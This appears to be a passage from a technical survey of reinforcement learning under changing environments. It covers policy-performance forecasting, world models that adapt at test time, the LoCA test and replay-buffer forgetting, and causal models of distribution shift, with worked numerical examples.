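Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator on a simulated recommender system with seasonal tastes, a task with a moving goal, and a diabetes treatment simulator in which the patient's response to insulin oscillates. They compared it with a method that learns only from the latest data and one that weights all past data equally. Both performed worse as the environment changed faster, while Prognosticator was more robust. In the diabetes task, Prognosticator's weighted least-squares version did best. The estimates were so noisy that its ordinary least-squares version did no better than the method that learns only from the latest data.

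For these tests, the researchers fitted sines and cosines of time instead of a straight line. They also added a bonus for random exploration, and the results depended heavily on its size. A bonus that was too large kept the policy from adapting quickly, while one that was too small let the policy overfit the forecast and made later estimates noisier.

Prognosticator has to forecast only one number per policy, however complex the environment is. But it keeps adjusting a single policy, and Xie and colleagues argue that this can cause a lag when conditions change quickly. LILAC can instead switch behaviour as soon as its predicted z changes.

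### When a trend is worth extending

Suppose a learner fits a line to n observations of a steadily drifting mean, with noise of standard deviation σ. Its forecast for the next step has no lag, so the expected squared error comes only from noise:

σ² × (4n + 2)/(n(n − 1)) ≈ 4σ²/n

Removing the lag therefore makes the noise error about four times that of a plain average. In the earlier tracking example, with σ = 1 and a drift of 0.01 per step, the best sliding window had an error of 0.055. The line does better only once the trend has held for about 74 steps. The same calculation for other rates of drift gives:

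| Drift per step | Error of the best window | Steps before the line does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0026 | about 1,560 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | about 74 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | about 20 |

After 200 steps at the middle rate, the line's error is 0.020, less than half the window's. Extrapolation therefore helps when a trend is strong compared with the noise or lasts a long time.

After a trend reverses, the line can predict worse than the window. Suppose the learner fits the line to the latest 100 observations, and the mean starts to fall at the same rate as it had been rising. Before the reversal, the line's error was 0.041, compared with about 0.055 for the best window. After another 27 steps, the best window contains only observations from the new trend, and its error is again about 0.055. The line is still fitted to 73 observations from the old trend, and its error is about 0.13. Its extra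 error per step is now about five times the 0.014 by which it had beaten the window before the reversal.

### Seasons and wear

Prognosticator assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions do not cause the change. Later methods relax each assumption.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, estimate a policy's future performance largely from past data on comparable dates instead of from a trend. To estimate how a policy will perform next Monday, their method, OPFV, uses data from past Mondays. If the data are spread evenly over the week, each Monday record gets a weight of 7 and all others get 0, in addition to the usual importance weights. A regression model estimates the remaining difference between past Mondays and the next one. Finer categories, such as Mondays in July, reduce bias but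 leave fewer records, so the estimate is noisier.

In a test on a month of logs from a video app, the researchers trained each method to recommend videos for the following month. The score was watch time divided by the video's length. OPFV scored 1.60 using the day of the week and 1.67 using time categories chosen from the data. Prognosticator scored 1.39, below the 1.48 of a regression method that assumes nothing changes. These differences are uncertain because the standard deviation across the ten runs was about 0.6 for both OPFV and Prognosticator.

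In a simulation with eight seasons, OPFV used one year of data to estimate a policy's value in the next. Its estimates followed the seasonal changes closely, while Prognosticator sometimes made large errors. But one year contains each season only once, so OPFV could not learn from the data that the seasons repeat. That information came from its time categories. When these categories explained little of the reward, OPFV performed about as well as the other methods.

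An agent whose own actions cause the change needs a different kind of forecast. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward of 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which reduces all later rewards. If each day of running reduces them by 1%, after 23 days the robot earns 7.9 by running, less than the 8 it would earn if it had always walked. Running still earns more than walking on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep choosing to run and make the damage worse.

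Their method, OPEN, forecasts a policy's next performance from its present performance and the policy the robot actually follows. It assumes that conditions may change but always respond to actions in the same way. If the robot mostly ran in the past, the estimated rewards for walking also declined, and extending this decline would underestimate the performance of a robot that walks every day. OPEN therefore uses importance weighting a second time to estimate how the value of walking would have changed if the robot had walked.

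Plain least squares also gives biased results here, because the past performances used to make the forecast are noisy estimates. OPEN corrects for this with instrumental variables, a statistical technique for noisy inputs. In tests, it often predicted performance better than earlier methods, even when the agent did not cause the change.

### Correcting a forecast during an episode

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with evidence from the current episode, much as Xie and colleagues had suggested. In its tasks, a hidden error shifts everything the agent observes by an amount that stays constant within each episode, as a badly calibrated position sensor would. The errors follow real-world time series, and the agent learns their true values only after a block of episodes.

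Their method, FORL, first forecasts the error with Lag-Llama, a general forecasting model that needs no further training for the task. It then uses the agent's own movements to correct the forecast. If a robot in a maze moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A second model generates positions that fit these movements, and FORL chooses the forecast closest to one of them. The scores for two mazes show how much each part adds:

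| Test | No forecast | Forecast only | Forecast and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, average of five time series | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze, average of five time series | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Large maze, one of the five series | 16.2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |

On the series in the last row, acting on the forecast alone was worse than ignoring the error. Inferring the position from movements alone worked about as well as forecasting alone, and combining the two nearly doubled the score.

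Another way to deal with a poor forecast is to act more cautiously when its likely error is larger. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to simulated driving, where traffic density and other drivers' aggressiveness can change between episodes. The method infers these hidden conditions from the start of each episode and forecasts them at least ten episodes ahead. It uses the errors of its past forecasts to define a range of plausible conditions. Before each action, it simulates possible manoeuvres and rejects any that would bring the car too close to another vehicle under conditions sampled from this range. If no manoeuvre is safe, the car brakes.

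In a test where conditions had a 30% chance of changing after each episode, the collision rates were:

| Safety rule | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed distance rule | 6.72% |
| Rule based on inferred conditions | 2.74% |
| Rule based on forecast, without measured errors | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone prevented few additional collisions, possibly because the changes came at random times. Allowing for the forecast's errors prevented most of the remaining collisions. The full method also reduced collisions from about 5.5% to 0.2% when conditions never changed, which means much of its benefit comes from careful driving in general.

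## World models and how they are corrected when the environment shifts

Tomashevskiy's driving method simulates each manoeuvre before the car makes it. A world model lets an agent run such simulations without a hand-written simulator, because the agent learns from data what tends to follow each action. But an accurate model can become inaccurate when conditions change.

### Inside a latent world model

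A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and many of them have no bearing on what the agent should do. A latent world model compresses each observation into a more compact form, the latent state, and makes its predictions there. It works in up to four steps:

1. An encoder converts the observation into a latent state z.
2. A predictor takes z and an action and outputs the next latent state. Feeding this output back in with a second action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and so on.
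3. A reward head, which some designs omit, predicts the reward in each latent state.
4. A planner or a policy uses the predicted sequences to choose actions.

The Dreamer family uses its predictions to train a policy. Several 2026 experiments on changing environments build on its third version, DreamerV3. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, describe its core with three equations:

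hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

Here h is a running memory of the past, a is the action and x is the observation. The distribution q uses the latest observation, and p does not. Training makes the two distributions similar, so the model can use p to continue a sequence after the observations stop. A decoder converts the latent states into predicted observations.

The policy is then trained on imagined sequences, which the model generates 15 steps at a time. The policy network, called the actor, chooses the actions, and a critic, like the one in LILAC, estimates the reward that comes after the 15 steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses each action directly from the latent state, whereas PlaNet, an earlier relative of Dreamer, searches for a good sequence of actions at every step.

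Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also plan at every step, but they never reconstruct the observation. Training measures the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next camera image (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026, *AdaJEPA*). A network could reduce this difference to zero by encoding every image identically. Training can prevent this collapse by holding the target encoding fixed during each update or by adding a penalty.

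A JEPA needs no rewards. The user supplies an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for actions that minimise

Σₖ wₖ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − z_g‖²

where the weights wₖ set how much each future step counts. One common planner draws 200 random action sequences, keeps the 30 best, draws 200 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 10 rounds. The agent carries out only the first part of the best plan before it plans again, as in the foraging task.

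JEPA world models in use in 2026 differ mainly in their encoders. DINO-WM uses a ready-made image encoder that represents each image as 196 vectors of 384 numbers. Temporal straightening trains its own encoder so that movements follow straighter paths through the latent space, which makes planning easier. LeWM trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

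Suppose a world model is trained on a toy car that moves g units for each unit of motor command, and g is always 1 in training. If the wheels start to slip and g falls to 0.8, the model still predicts that 15 units of command will move the car 15 units, but the car moves only 12. Generating thousands of futures with the model doesn't correct this error, because g is 1 in all of them.

How well the model copes depends on what its training data contained:

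- If g never varied, the value 1 is built into the network's parameters, and only further training will change it.
- If g varied, the latent state can include an estimate of g inferred from the last few movements. The agent then adjusts quickly, but only after the car has slipped.
- If the data also showed what makes g change, such as rain, the model can predict the slipping before the car reaches the wet floor.

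A predictive model can anticipate a change in the environment's rules only if its variables include whatever drives that change. A correlation, such as the one between rain and slipping, is enough to predict the change as long as the correlation holds.

The world model also has to predict far enough ahead. Domberg and Schildbach's model car makes 20 decisions per second, so DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps cover 0.75 seconds. Tyre wear would have little visible effect in that time, even if the latent state included it, so the critic's value estimates would have to reflect its later effects.

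An agent without information about what drives a change has to wait for evidence of the change. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) tests this in a maze where a gate on the agent's route closes. An agent with a frozen model kept heading for the closed gate and failed. An agent that updated its model recovered, but only once the gate came into view. Its delay was shorter when it could see farther and longer when the gate was farther away. An "oracle" agent abandoned the route almost immediately. The updating rule was correct, so the delay came from missing information.

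### Prediction error as the signal

After the environment changes, the agent can compare each predicted observation with the real one. It can compute the difference without extra data collection, rewards or human labels.

In the toy car, let e be the distance the car actually moved minus the predicted distance. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the model's estimate of g to

g + ηae

where a is the command. For a command of 1, this is the discounted average from tracking, m + α(x − m), with η in place of α. Correcting a world model is therefore a form of tracking, though one correction can improve the predictions for many different plans.

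Each step multiplies the remaining error in g by 1 − ηa². With η = 0.6 and commands of 1, each step shrinks the error to 40% of its previous size. With commands of 2, the factor is −1.4, so the estimate overshoots by more at every step. A learning rate that is safe for gentle driving can therefore make the model diverge when the car accelerates hard. In a neural network, corrections based on a few recent observations can also cause catastrophic forgetting.

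### Retraining a robot while it works

Domberg and Schildbach's system, based on DreamerV3, retrains its whole world model and policy when its predictions fail. It continually compares its 15-step predictions of observations and rewards with the outcomes. Retraining begins when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, and continues until the errors, the reward and several internal measures of learning have settled.

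| Robot | Change | Steps to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 for most measures |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal | One leg's motors cut to a third of their speed | About 5,000 for a stable walk |
| Real model car, 1:10 scale | Move from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 for stable driving, 40,000 to regain its reward |
| Real model car, 1:10 scale | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 |

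For the real car, 10,000 steps take about 8 minutes and 40,000 take about 33. The car crashed as it learned, and Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that such exploration often rules the method out for real use. Adaptation can also fail, as in one ANYmal run where the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt.

The socks reduced the car's reward by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly rose. The error in one variable, the car's turning speed, had a clear peak, but averaging over all the variables probably hid it. The change could still be detected from the drop in reward.

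### One small update per plan

AdaJEPA makes much smaller corrections. After executing each part of a plan, it takes one gradient step on the prediction error over the five most recent transitions, then plans again with the updated model. By default, it changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor. Every task starts from the original parameters, so neither helpful nor harmful updates carry over to the next task.

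Wang and colleagues tested AdaJEPA on simulated tasks that involve pushing a block into position or moving through a maze. With blocks of unfamiliar shapes, it nearly doubled the success rate of the frozen model. For the mazes, the success rates with a gradient-based planner were:

| Maze test | Frozen model | Last layers updated | First predictor layer and last encoder layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|
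| No change | 82.7% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Lower mass | 77.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Stronger damping | 77.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| New layouts | 53.3% | 66.0% | 78.7% |

The gains were small when the physics changed, and several were within the variation between runs. The frozen model already did well on these tests, possibly because it receives three frames of history from which it can infer the new physics. New layouts left more room for improvement.

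The best layers to update depended on the change. For new block shapes, correcting the predictor alone was enough. For visual changes and new mazes, updating the encoder too helped, since the mismatch also affected how the model represented its observations. The gains were modest when the block or the visual reference marker turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart.

A single step at the learning rate used in training was a reliable default. Higher rates could also work with one step but became less stable with several, while lower rates often needed more steps. The update added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

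Adaptation can also make up for limited training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one block shape succeeded with that shape 28.1% of the time when frozen and 60.8% when adapted with AdaJEPA. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 43.5%. But Wang and colleagues note that such light corrections may not be enough if the new environment requires features that the encoder never learned.

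### Accurate predictions and poor plans

An agent with a world model may never correct its mistakes about actions it doesn't take, just as CLaP can miss a new shortcut while its old route works. If the model wrongly predicts that a doorway is blocked, the planner avoids the doorway, and the model's prediction error may fall to zero on the routes the agent takes.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this with a method called OpTTA, short for optimistic test-time adaptation. It keeps AdaJEPA's procedure but adds a second term to the objective:

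L = L_pred + αₖL_plan

L_pred is the prediction error on recent transitions. L_plan is the model's predicted distance to the goal, averaged over the planner's 200 candidate plans. The update adjusts the model to reduce both, so it favours versions of the model in which the goal is easier to reach. If such a version is wrong, the agent's next attempt produces evidence against it.

The weight αₖ controls the strength of this optimism. At planning round k of 30, it scales the second term's gradient to about √(k/30) times the size of the first term's. The optimism therefore starts at zero, and the two gradients are about equal in size by the end.

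Mete and colleagues compared the methods across eight groups of tests with changed images, objects or physics, updating only the predictor. AdaJEPA raised success by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the frozen model and OpTTA by 13.5. When they also updated the encoder, in seven of these groups, the gains were 7.5 and 13.5 points. Individual results with only the predictor updated varied widely:

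| Test | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, degraded images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Block pushing, new colours | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| Block pushing, new shapes | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, changed physics | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Two rooms, degraded images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |

The first four rows use temporal straightening and the last uses LeWM. In the two-room navigation task, both methods did worse than the frozen model even when the environment had not changed. Mete and colleagues have not explained why, so a designer cannot assume adaptation is harmless.

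Two further tests support the proposed explanation of why optimism helps. Reversing the sign of the second term, which made the model pessimistic, lowered success below AdaJEPA's. OpTTA's predictions for the agent's own actions were not consistently better than AdaJEPA's. When a robot arm had to reach for a target, OpTTA's advantage was in predicting a successful route that the agent had never taken. In block pushing, the two methods predicted such routes about equally well.

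OpTTA added about 20 milliseconds per round for the two smaller models. For DINO-WM, it raised the time per round from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds, or to 3.3 seconds if it used only the 30 best plans.

### Bumps and lasting changes

A large prediction error is best corrected quickly if it comes from a lasting change, such as a heavy load, and slowly if it comes from a brief disturbance, such as a knock. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles the two cases with corrections on different timescales.

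Their model contains three fixed expert networks that predict a robot's next position and speed. Each expert has two adjustable states:

- The fast state responds immediately to the latest error and then loses 20% of its value per step. After 10 steps, 11% of a correction is left, and after 40 steps almost none.
- The slow state adds up errors over several steps and does not decay. It gives less weight to an error when the errors are noisy.

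The errors also shift weight towards the experts that fit the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained the networks that make these adjustments, using robots whose loads, friction or motors changed without warning. In use, ε-WM changes only its fast and slow states and the weights given to the experts, so it needs no gradient steps.

In tests, each model received 64 steps of observations and then predicted the next 40, or two seconds of movement. On five simulated datasets, ε-WM's average error was 16.4% to 33.7% lower than that of the best of ten other models. On recordings of real drone flights with engine or control faults, its average error was at least 13.1% lower.

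The fast and slow states had different roles. Removing the fast state raised the error in the first predicted step by between 5% and 61%. Removing the slow state raised the error at step 40 by between 10% and 38%. The slow state moved more after a lasting change than before it, but a brief disturbance did not increase its movement.

Better prediction also helped with control. In a simulated running task with failing joints, a planner scored 93.1 with ε-WM, 13.8 more than with the second-best model. When gravity, damping and mass went beyond their training ranges, ε-WM's error was at least 5.9% lower than every other model's, a smaller lead than the 16.4% within those ranges. The method works with measured positions and speeds, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet extended it to camera images or used it to control a real robot.

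### The LoCA test

An agent with a good world model should be able to observe a change in one place and adjust its decisions everywhere the change matters. A driver who finds a bridge closed can choose a new route from anywhere in the city without repeating every journey. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test of this ability in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation), based on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in animals and people.

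The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and the test has three phases:

1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent explores everywhere and learns to go to T1 from most places.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. The agent now starts only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it experiences the new reward but never revisits T2.
3. The agent again starts from anywhere. It should go to T2 from most places.

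The small change reverses the best route almost everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97 in a simple grid, which makes a reward twice as large worth up to 22 extra steps. An agent that has kept its map and corrected the reward at T1 can work out the new routes at once, whereas a model-free agent has to relearn them by travelling.

In the grid, a planner with an exact table of the environment switched immediately, but MuZero, a deep learning agent known for its strong play in board games and Atari, did not. On a version of the MountainCar task, MuZero did better than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, but fell well short of ideal planning. Its best score was equivalent to about 2,240 training steps of total failure after the change, compared with about 7,300 for Sarsa(λ).

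Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that part of MuZero's model depends on its old behaviour. A prediction of where the agent will be five steps after an action depends on what the agent does in between. In the grid, a one-step model needed the equivalent of about 1,700 steps to adapt, while a five-step model needed about 35,000.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* by measuring whether an agent gets close to the best possible reward during phase 2. They evaluated its policy from starting points throughout the environment while training continued only near T1. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed this test when controlling a simulated arm from camera images.

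The replay buffer caused much of the problem. If the agents kept their old data, the model continued to train on the old reward at T1. If the researchers cleared the buffer at the change, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere, including at T2.

If a share p of the buffer's records for T1 are old, their average reward is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p. This average exceeds T2's reward of 2, and so would mislead the agent, when more than a third of the records are old. In a later test of DreamerV2 with a large buffer, the predicted reward at T1 was about 2.5, the average for an equal mixture of old and new records.

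### Forgetting only what is out of date

That later test comes from *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023). When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest record, wherever that record came from. The paper's buffer, LoFo, discards the oldest record in the new record's neighbourhood. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1, and the records of T2 remain.

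To identify neighbours, LoFo first trains a network on data from random exploration. The network places two situations close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. When a new record arrives, LoFo finds all stored records within a set distance of it. If there are already enough of them, it removes the oldest.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 need unbroken sequences for training, so removing single records would damage their data. For these agents, LoFo keeps the sequence but deletes the outdated reward. The model can still use old sequences to learn how the arm moves, without learning the old reward.

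With LoFo, both agents passed the test, as did deep Dyna-Q, a simpler agent that had failed with ordinary buffers of every size tried. On MountainCar, LoFo held about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. The failure was therefore not inherent in learned world models, but these tests covered only reward changes in small, easily explored environments. If the dynamics also change, situations that were one step apart may no longer be neighbours.

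Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, changed the model as well as the buffer. Their agent groups situations by reward and gives each group its own reward head. In the LoCA test, the groups were T1, T2 and everywhere else. When an unexpected reward appears, the agent clears that group's old records from the buffer and retrains only that group's reward head, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

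This agent adapted much faster than LoFo. It also passed harder versions of the test with noisy rewards and a slippery floor around T1. But the rewards divide these environments neatly into groups, and they may not do so elsewhere.

A correct world model doesn't guarantee a correct policy. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports tests of DreamerV3-type agents on a series of tasks, in which a world model with a complete replay buffer retained almost everything measured about the old tasks, but the actor lost the skills. Ordinary reinforcement learning on imagined sequences did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training the actor to imitate the best imagined sequences restored it in all three, without any new experience.

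LoCA tests only one ability, so passing it is just a first step. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the test changes a single local reward and regularly returns the agent to a starting position. Success does not show that an agent can revise the right parts of its model throughout a long, uninterrupted lifetime. LoCA also does not test anticipation, because nothing in phase 1 suggests that the reward will fall.

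### How much old experience to keep

Some changes affect almost every record in the buffer. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walker by doubling gravity or halving motor strength. A CuSum test compared the model's prediction loss with a moving average, so that ordinary learning would not trigger it. In three runs with doubled gravity, the test detected the change within 200 to 1,000 frames and raised no earlier alarm.

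Yang then compared three responses, each starting at the known moment of the change. These are the average scores over the next 90,000 frames:

| Response | Doubled gravity | Halved motor strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training on all data | 260 | 173 |
| Restart the dynamics model | 351 | 354 |
| Keep the model, discard old data | 414 | 404 |

The agent recovered faster when it kept its model than when it restarted it, though both approaches ended at a similar level. For a milder change, keeping the old data was better than discarding it, which reverses the earlier advice. When gravity rose by only half, much of the old experience was still valid, and the agent that kept its data recovered to a score of about 900, while the one that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. These results come from one task, with three runs per condition.

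Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose a quantity has shifted by M, and the agent has n_old observations from before the shift and n_new from after it, all with noise variance σ². The best weight for the old average is

(σ²/n_new) / (M² + σ²/n_old + σ²/n_new)

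With 10,000 old observations, 100 new ones and σ = 1, the old data should get 99% of the weight if nothing has changed, about 50% if the shift is 0.1, and 1% if the shift is 1.

The formula covers a single change, but old conditions can also return. Yang and colleagues therefore compared a buffer containing the full history with one containing only the latest 10,000 steps, again using DreamerV3 and the walker:

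| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

After a permanent change, every outdated record is older than every valid one, so the agent can decide what to discard by age alone. When motor strength alternated, a randomly chosen outdated record was older than a valid one only 54% of the time, barely above chance. A buffer designed to keep a varied sample of experience did about as well as the better of the other two in the alternating case, and slightly better after both permanent changes. When nothing changed, however, it scored 120 points lower than the full history.

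An agent that has just detected a loss of motor strength has to predict whether the loss is permanent or temporary to decide what to keep. The size of a change is not enough to decide this, because the same loss favoured forgetting when it was permanent and remembering when it was temporary.

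## Modelling the causes of a shift

The cause of a change often predicts how long it will last better than its size does. An overheated motor recovers as it cools, but a worn gear stays worn. A causal model represents which variables influence which, so an agent can use it to work out how a change in one variable will affect the others and which of the relations it has learned will still hold.

### The mop and the warning sign

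Suppose a delivery robot has to predict whether a corridor is wet. A cleaner mops the corridor on half of all days. When the robot arrives, a mopped corridor is wet 80% of the time and an unmopped one 10% of the time, because of spills. A caretaker puts out a warning sign 95% of the time when the floor is wet and, by mistake, 5% of the time when it is dry. The causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, is

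mopping → wet floor → sign

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value given its direct causes. The product of the three mechanisms gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(M, W, S) = P(M) × P(W | M) × P(S | W)

An intervention changes one mechanism from outside and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value, as in removing the sign, written do(S = 0). A soft intervention replaces one mechanism with another, as when the caretaker becomes more careful.

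Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Corridors without a sign are wet only 4% of the time, but if the robot removes the sign, the chance of a wet floor is still 45%, the average over all days.

The robot could predict wetness from the sign, which is right 95% of the time, or from the mopping, which is right 85% of the time. A learner with access to both would go by the sign alone, because the mopping never changes its best guess. The two predictors respond differently to changes:

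| Change | Predicting from the sign | Predicting from the mopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| The caretaker leaves the sign out all day | 45% | 85% |
| The cleaner mops on only 10% of days | 95% | 89% |
| A new floor dries fast, so mopped corridors are wet 20% of the time | 95% | 55% |

When the sign is always out, the predictor that relies on it predicts that every corridor is wet, while predictions based on mopping, the cause of wetness, are unaffected. But the new floor changes how mopping affects wetness, and predicting from mopping then does much worse than predicting from the sign. Using causes as inputs therefore doesn't by itself protect predictions from a shift. Once the changed mechanism is identified, a robot with the full graph can switch to the predictor that still works.

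### What observation cannot settle

The robot cannot always learn the graph from its records. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a correlation between storks and human births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, no amount of data on the two variables alone can distinguish these explanations.

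A third variable can help, because some graphs imply different patterns of independence. It doesn't help in the corridor, where three graphs fit the robot's records equally well:

- mopping → wet floor → sign
- mopping ← wet floor → sign
- mopping ← wet floor ← sign

In all three graphs, the mopping provides no further information about the sign once the robot knows whether the floor is wet. The order of events can narrow the choice if the robot sees the cleaner arrive before the floor gets wet. An experiment can also narrow it. If the robot moves the sign and the floor stays as it was, the third graph is wrong. The robot can also wait for something in the building to change.

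### When only a few mechanisms change

Changes help to identify causes if each one affects only part of the system. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, described in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few causal mechanisms. In the paper's example, the altitudes of weather stations may differ between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both countries.

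The fast-drying floor shows why this matters for learning. A model of the corridor needs five probabilities, whether it starts from the mopping or from the sign:

| Starting from the mopping | Before | After | Starting from the sign | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(mopped) | 0.50 | 0.50 | P(sign) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| P(wet, if mopped) | 0.80 | 0.20 | P(wet, if sign) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| P(wet, if not mopped) | 0.10 | 0.10 | P(wet, if no sign) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
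| P(sign, if wet) | 0.95 | 0.95 | P(mopped, if wet) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| P(sign, if dry) | 0.05 | 0.05 | P(mopped, if dry) | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Both models were equally accurate before the change, but afterwards the one that follows the causal order has to relearn one number, while the other has to relearn all five. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) presents this difference as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) argues that a correctly factored model should adapt with only a few updates and examples.

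A learner can also use this to find the graph. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) describes a baseline method that trains a model for each causal direction and chooses the one that adapts faster. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) instead counts how many mechanisms would have to change under each candidate graph, and chooses the graph with the fewest. With the fast-drying floor, the three corridor graphs require one, two and three changes. When the caretaker leaves the sign out, they require one, one and two, so that change can't distinguish the first two graphs. A learner can therefore find out more about causes by going through several different changes than by spending the same time in a stable environment.

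The hypothesis is hard to verify directly, as *A Meta-Transfer Objective* acknowledges. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) assumes it, giving each mechanism a small expected probability of changing in any new setting. CLaP, a planner that repairs one rule at a time, benefits from the same kind of sparsity.

Whether a change counts as small also depends on the choice of variables. Switching off a lamp alters one variable in a description of a room but nearly every pixel in a photograph of it. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) therefore expect changes to affect few variables only in a suitable high-level description. They recommend separating stable mechanisms from the variables that change. For example, the relation between mass and energy should hold whatever else happens, while a rule that a country's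 economy grows by 5% a year can fail as soon as conditions change.

### Moving to another building

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability sets out when a result from one setting can be carried over to another. It represents the differences between the settings as changes to particular mechanisms in a causal graph. A relation can be reused if those differences don't affect it, and some relations that change can be recalculated from the parts of the model that stay the same.

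Suppose the delivery robot has tried driving fast in its first building, choosing when to do so at random. It fell on 30% of wet floors and 2% of dry ones, or 14.6% of the time overall. It now moves to a building where the cleaner mops on only 10% of days but everything else is the same. With a star for the new building, its risk of falling is

P*(fall | do(fast)) = Σ P(fall | do(fast), w) × P*(w), summed over w = wet and dry

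The new chance of a wet floor is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The risk of falling is therefore 0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.02, or about 6.8%. The robot only has to find out how often the cleaner mops, and it can calculate the rest without driving fast in the new building. If the new building also has smoother tiles, the chance of falling on a wet floor may be different, and the robot has to measure that chance there or make a further assumption.

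Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that this theory covers learners whose assumptions are all about causal structure. Neural networks have other built-in biases, such as a bias towards simple functions, which might be enough to cope with a shift. Richens and Everitt therefore asked whether an agent could adapt to new conditions without learning a causal model.

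### What robust behaviour implies

Their answer is that it can't if it has to handle a wide enough range of shifts. The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that scores the outcome. It has four main assumptions:

- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, linked by a causal graph that includes all their common causes. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
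- The decision does not influence any environmental variable that affects the utility. A diagnosis usually meets this condition, while most robot control does not.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best for all of them.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and does well under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to "wet" or swapping "wet" and "dry".

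If the agent's policy is optimal under all these shifts, then in almost every such environment one can infer the causal graph from the agent's choices. One can also infer the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility, including those that affect it only through what the agent observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, one can infer an approximate model from its choices. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

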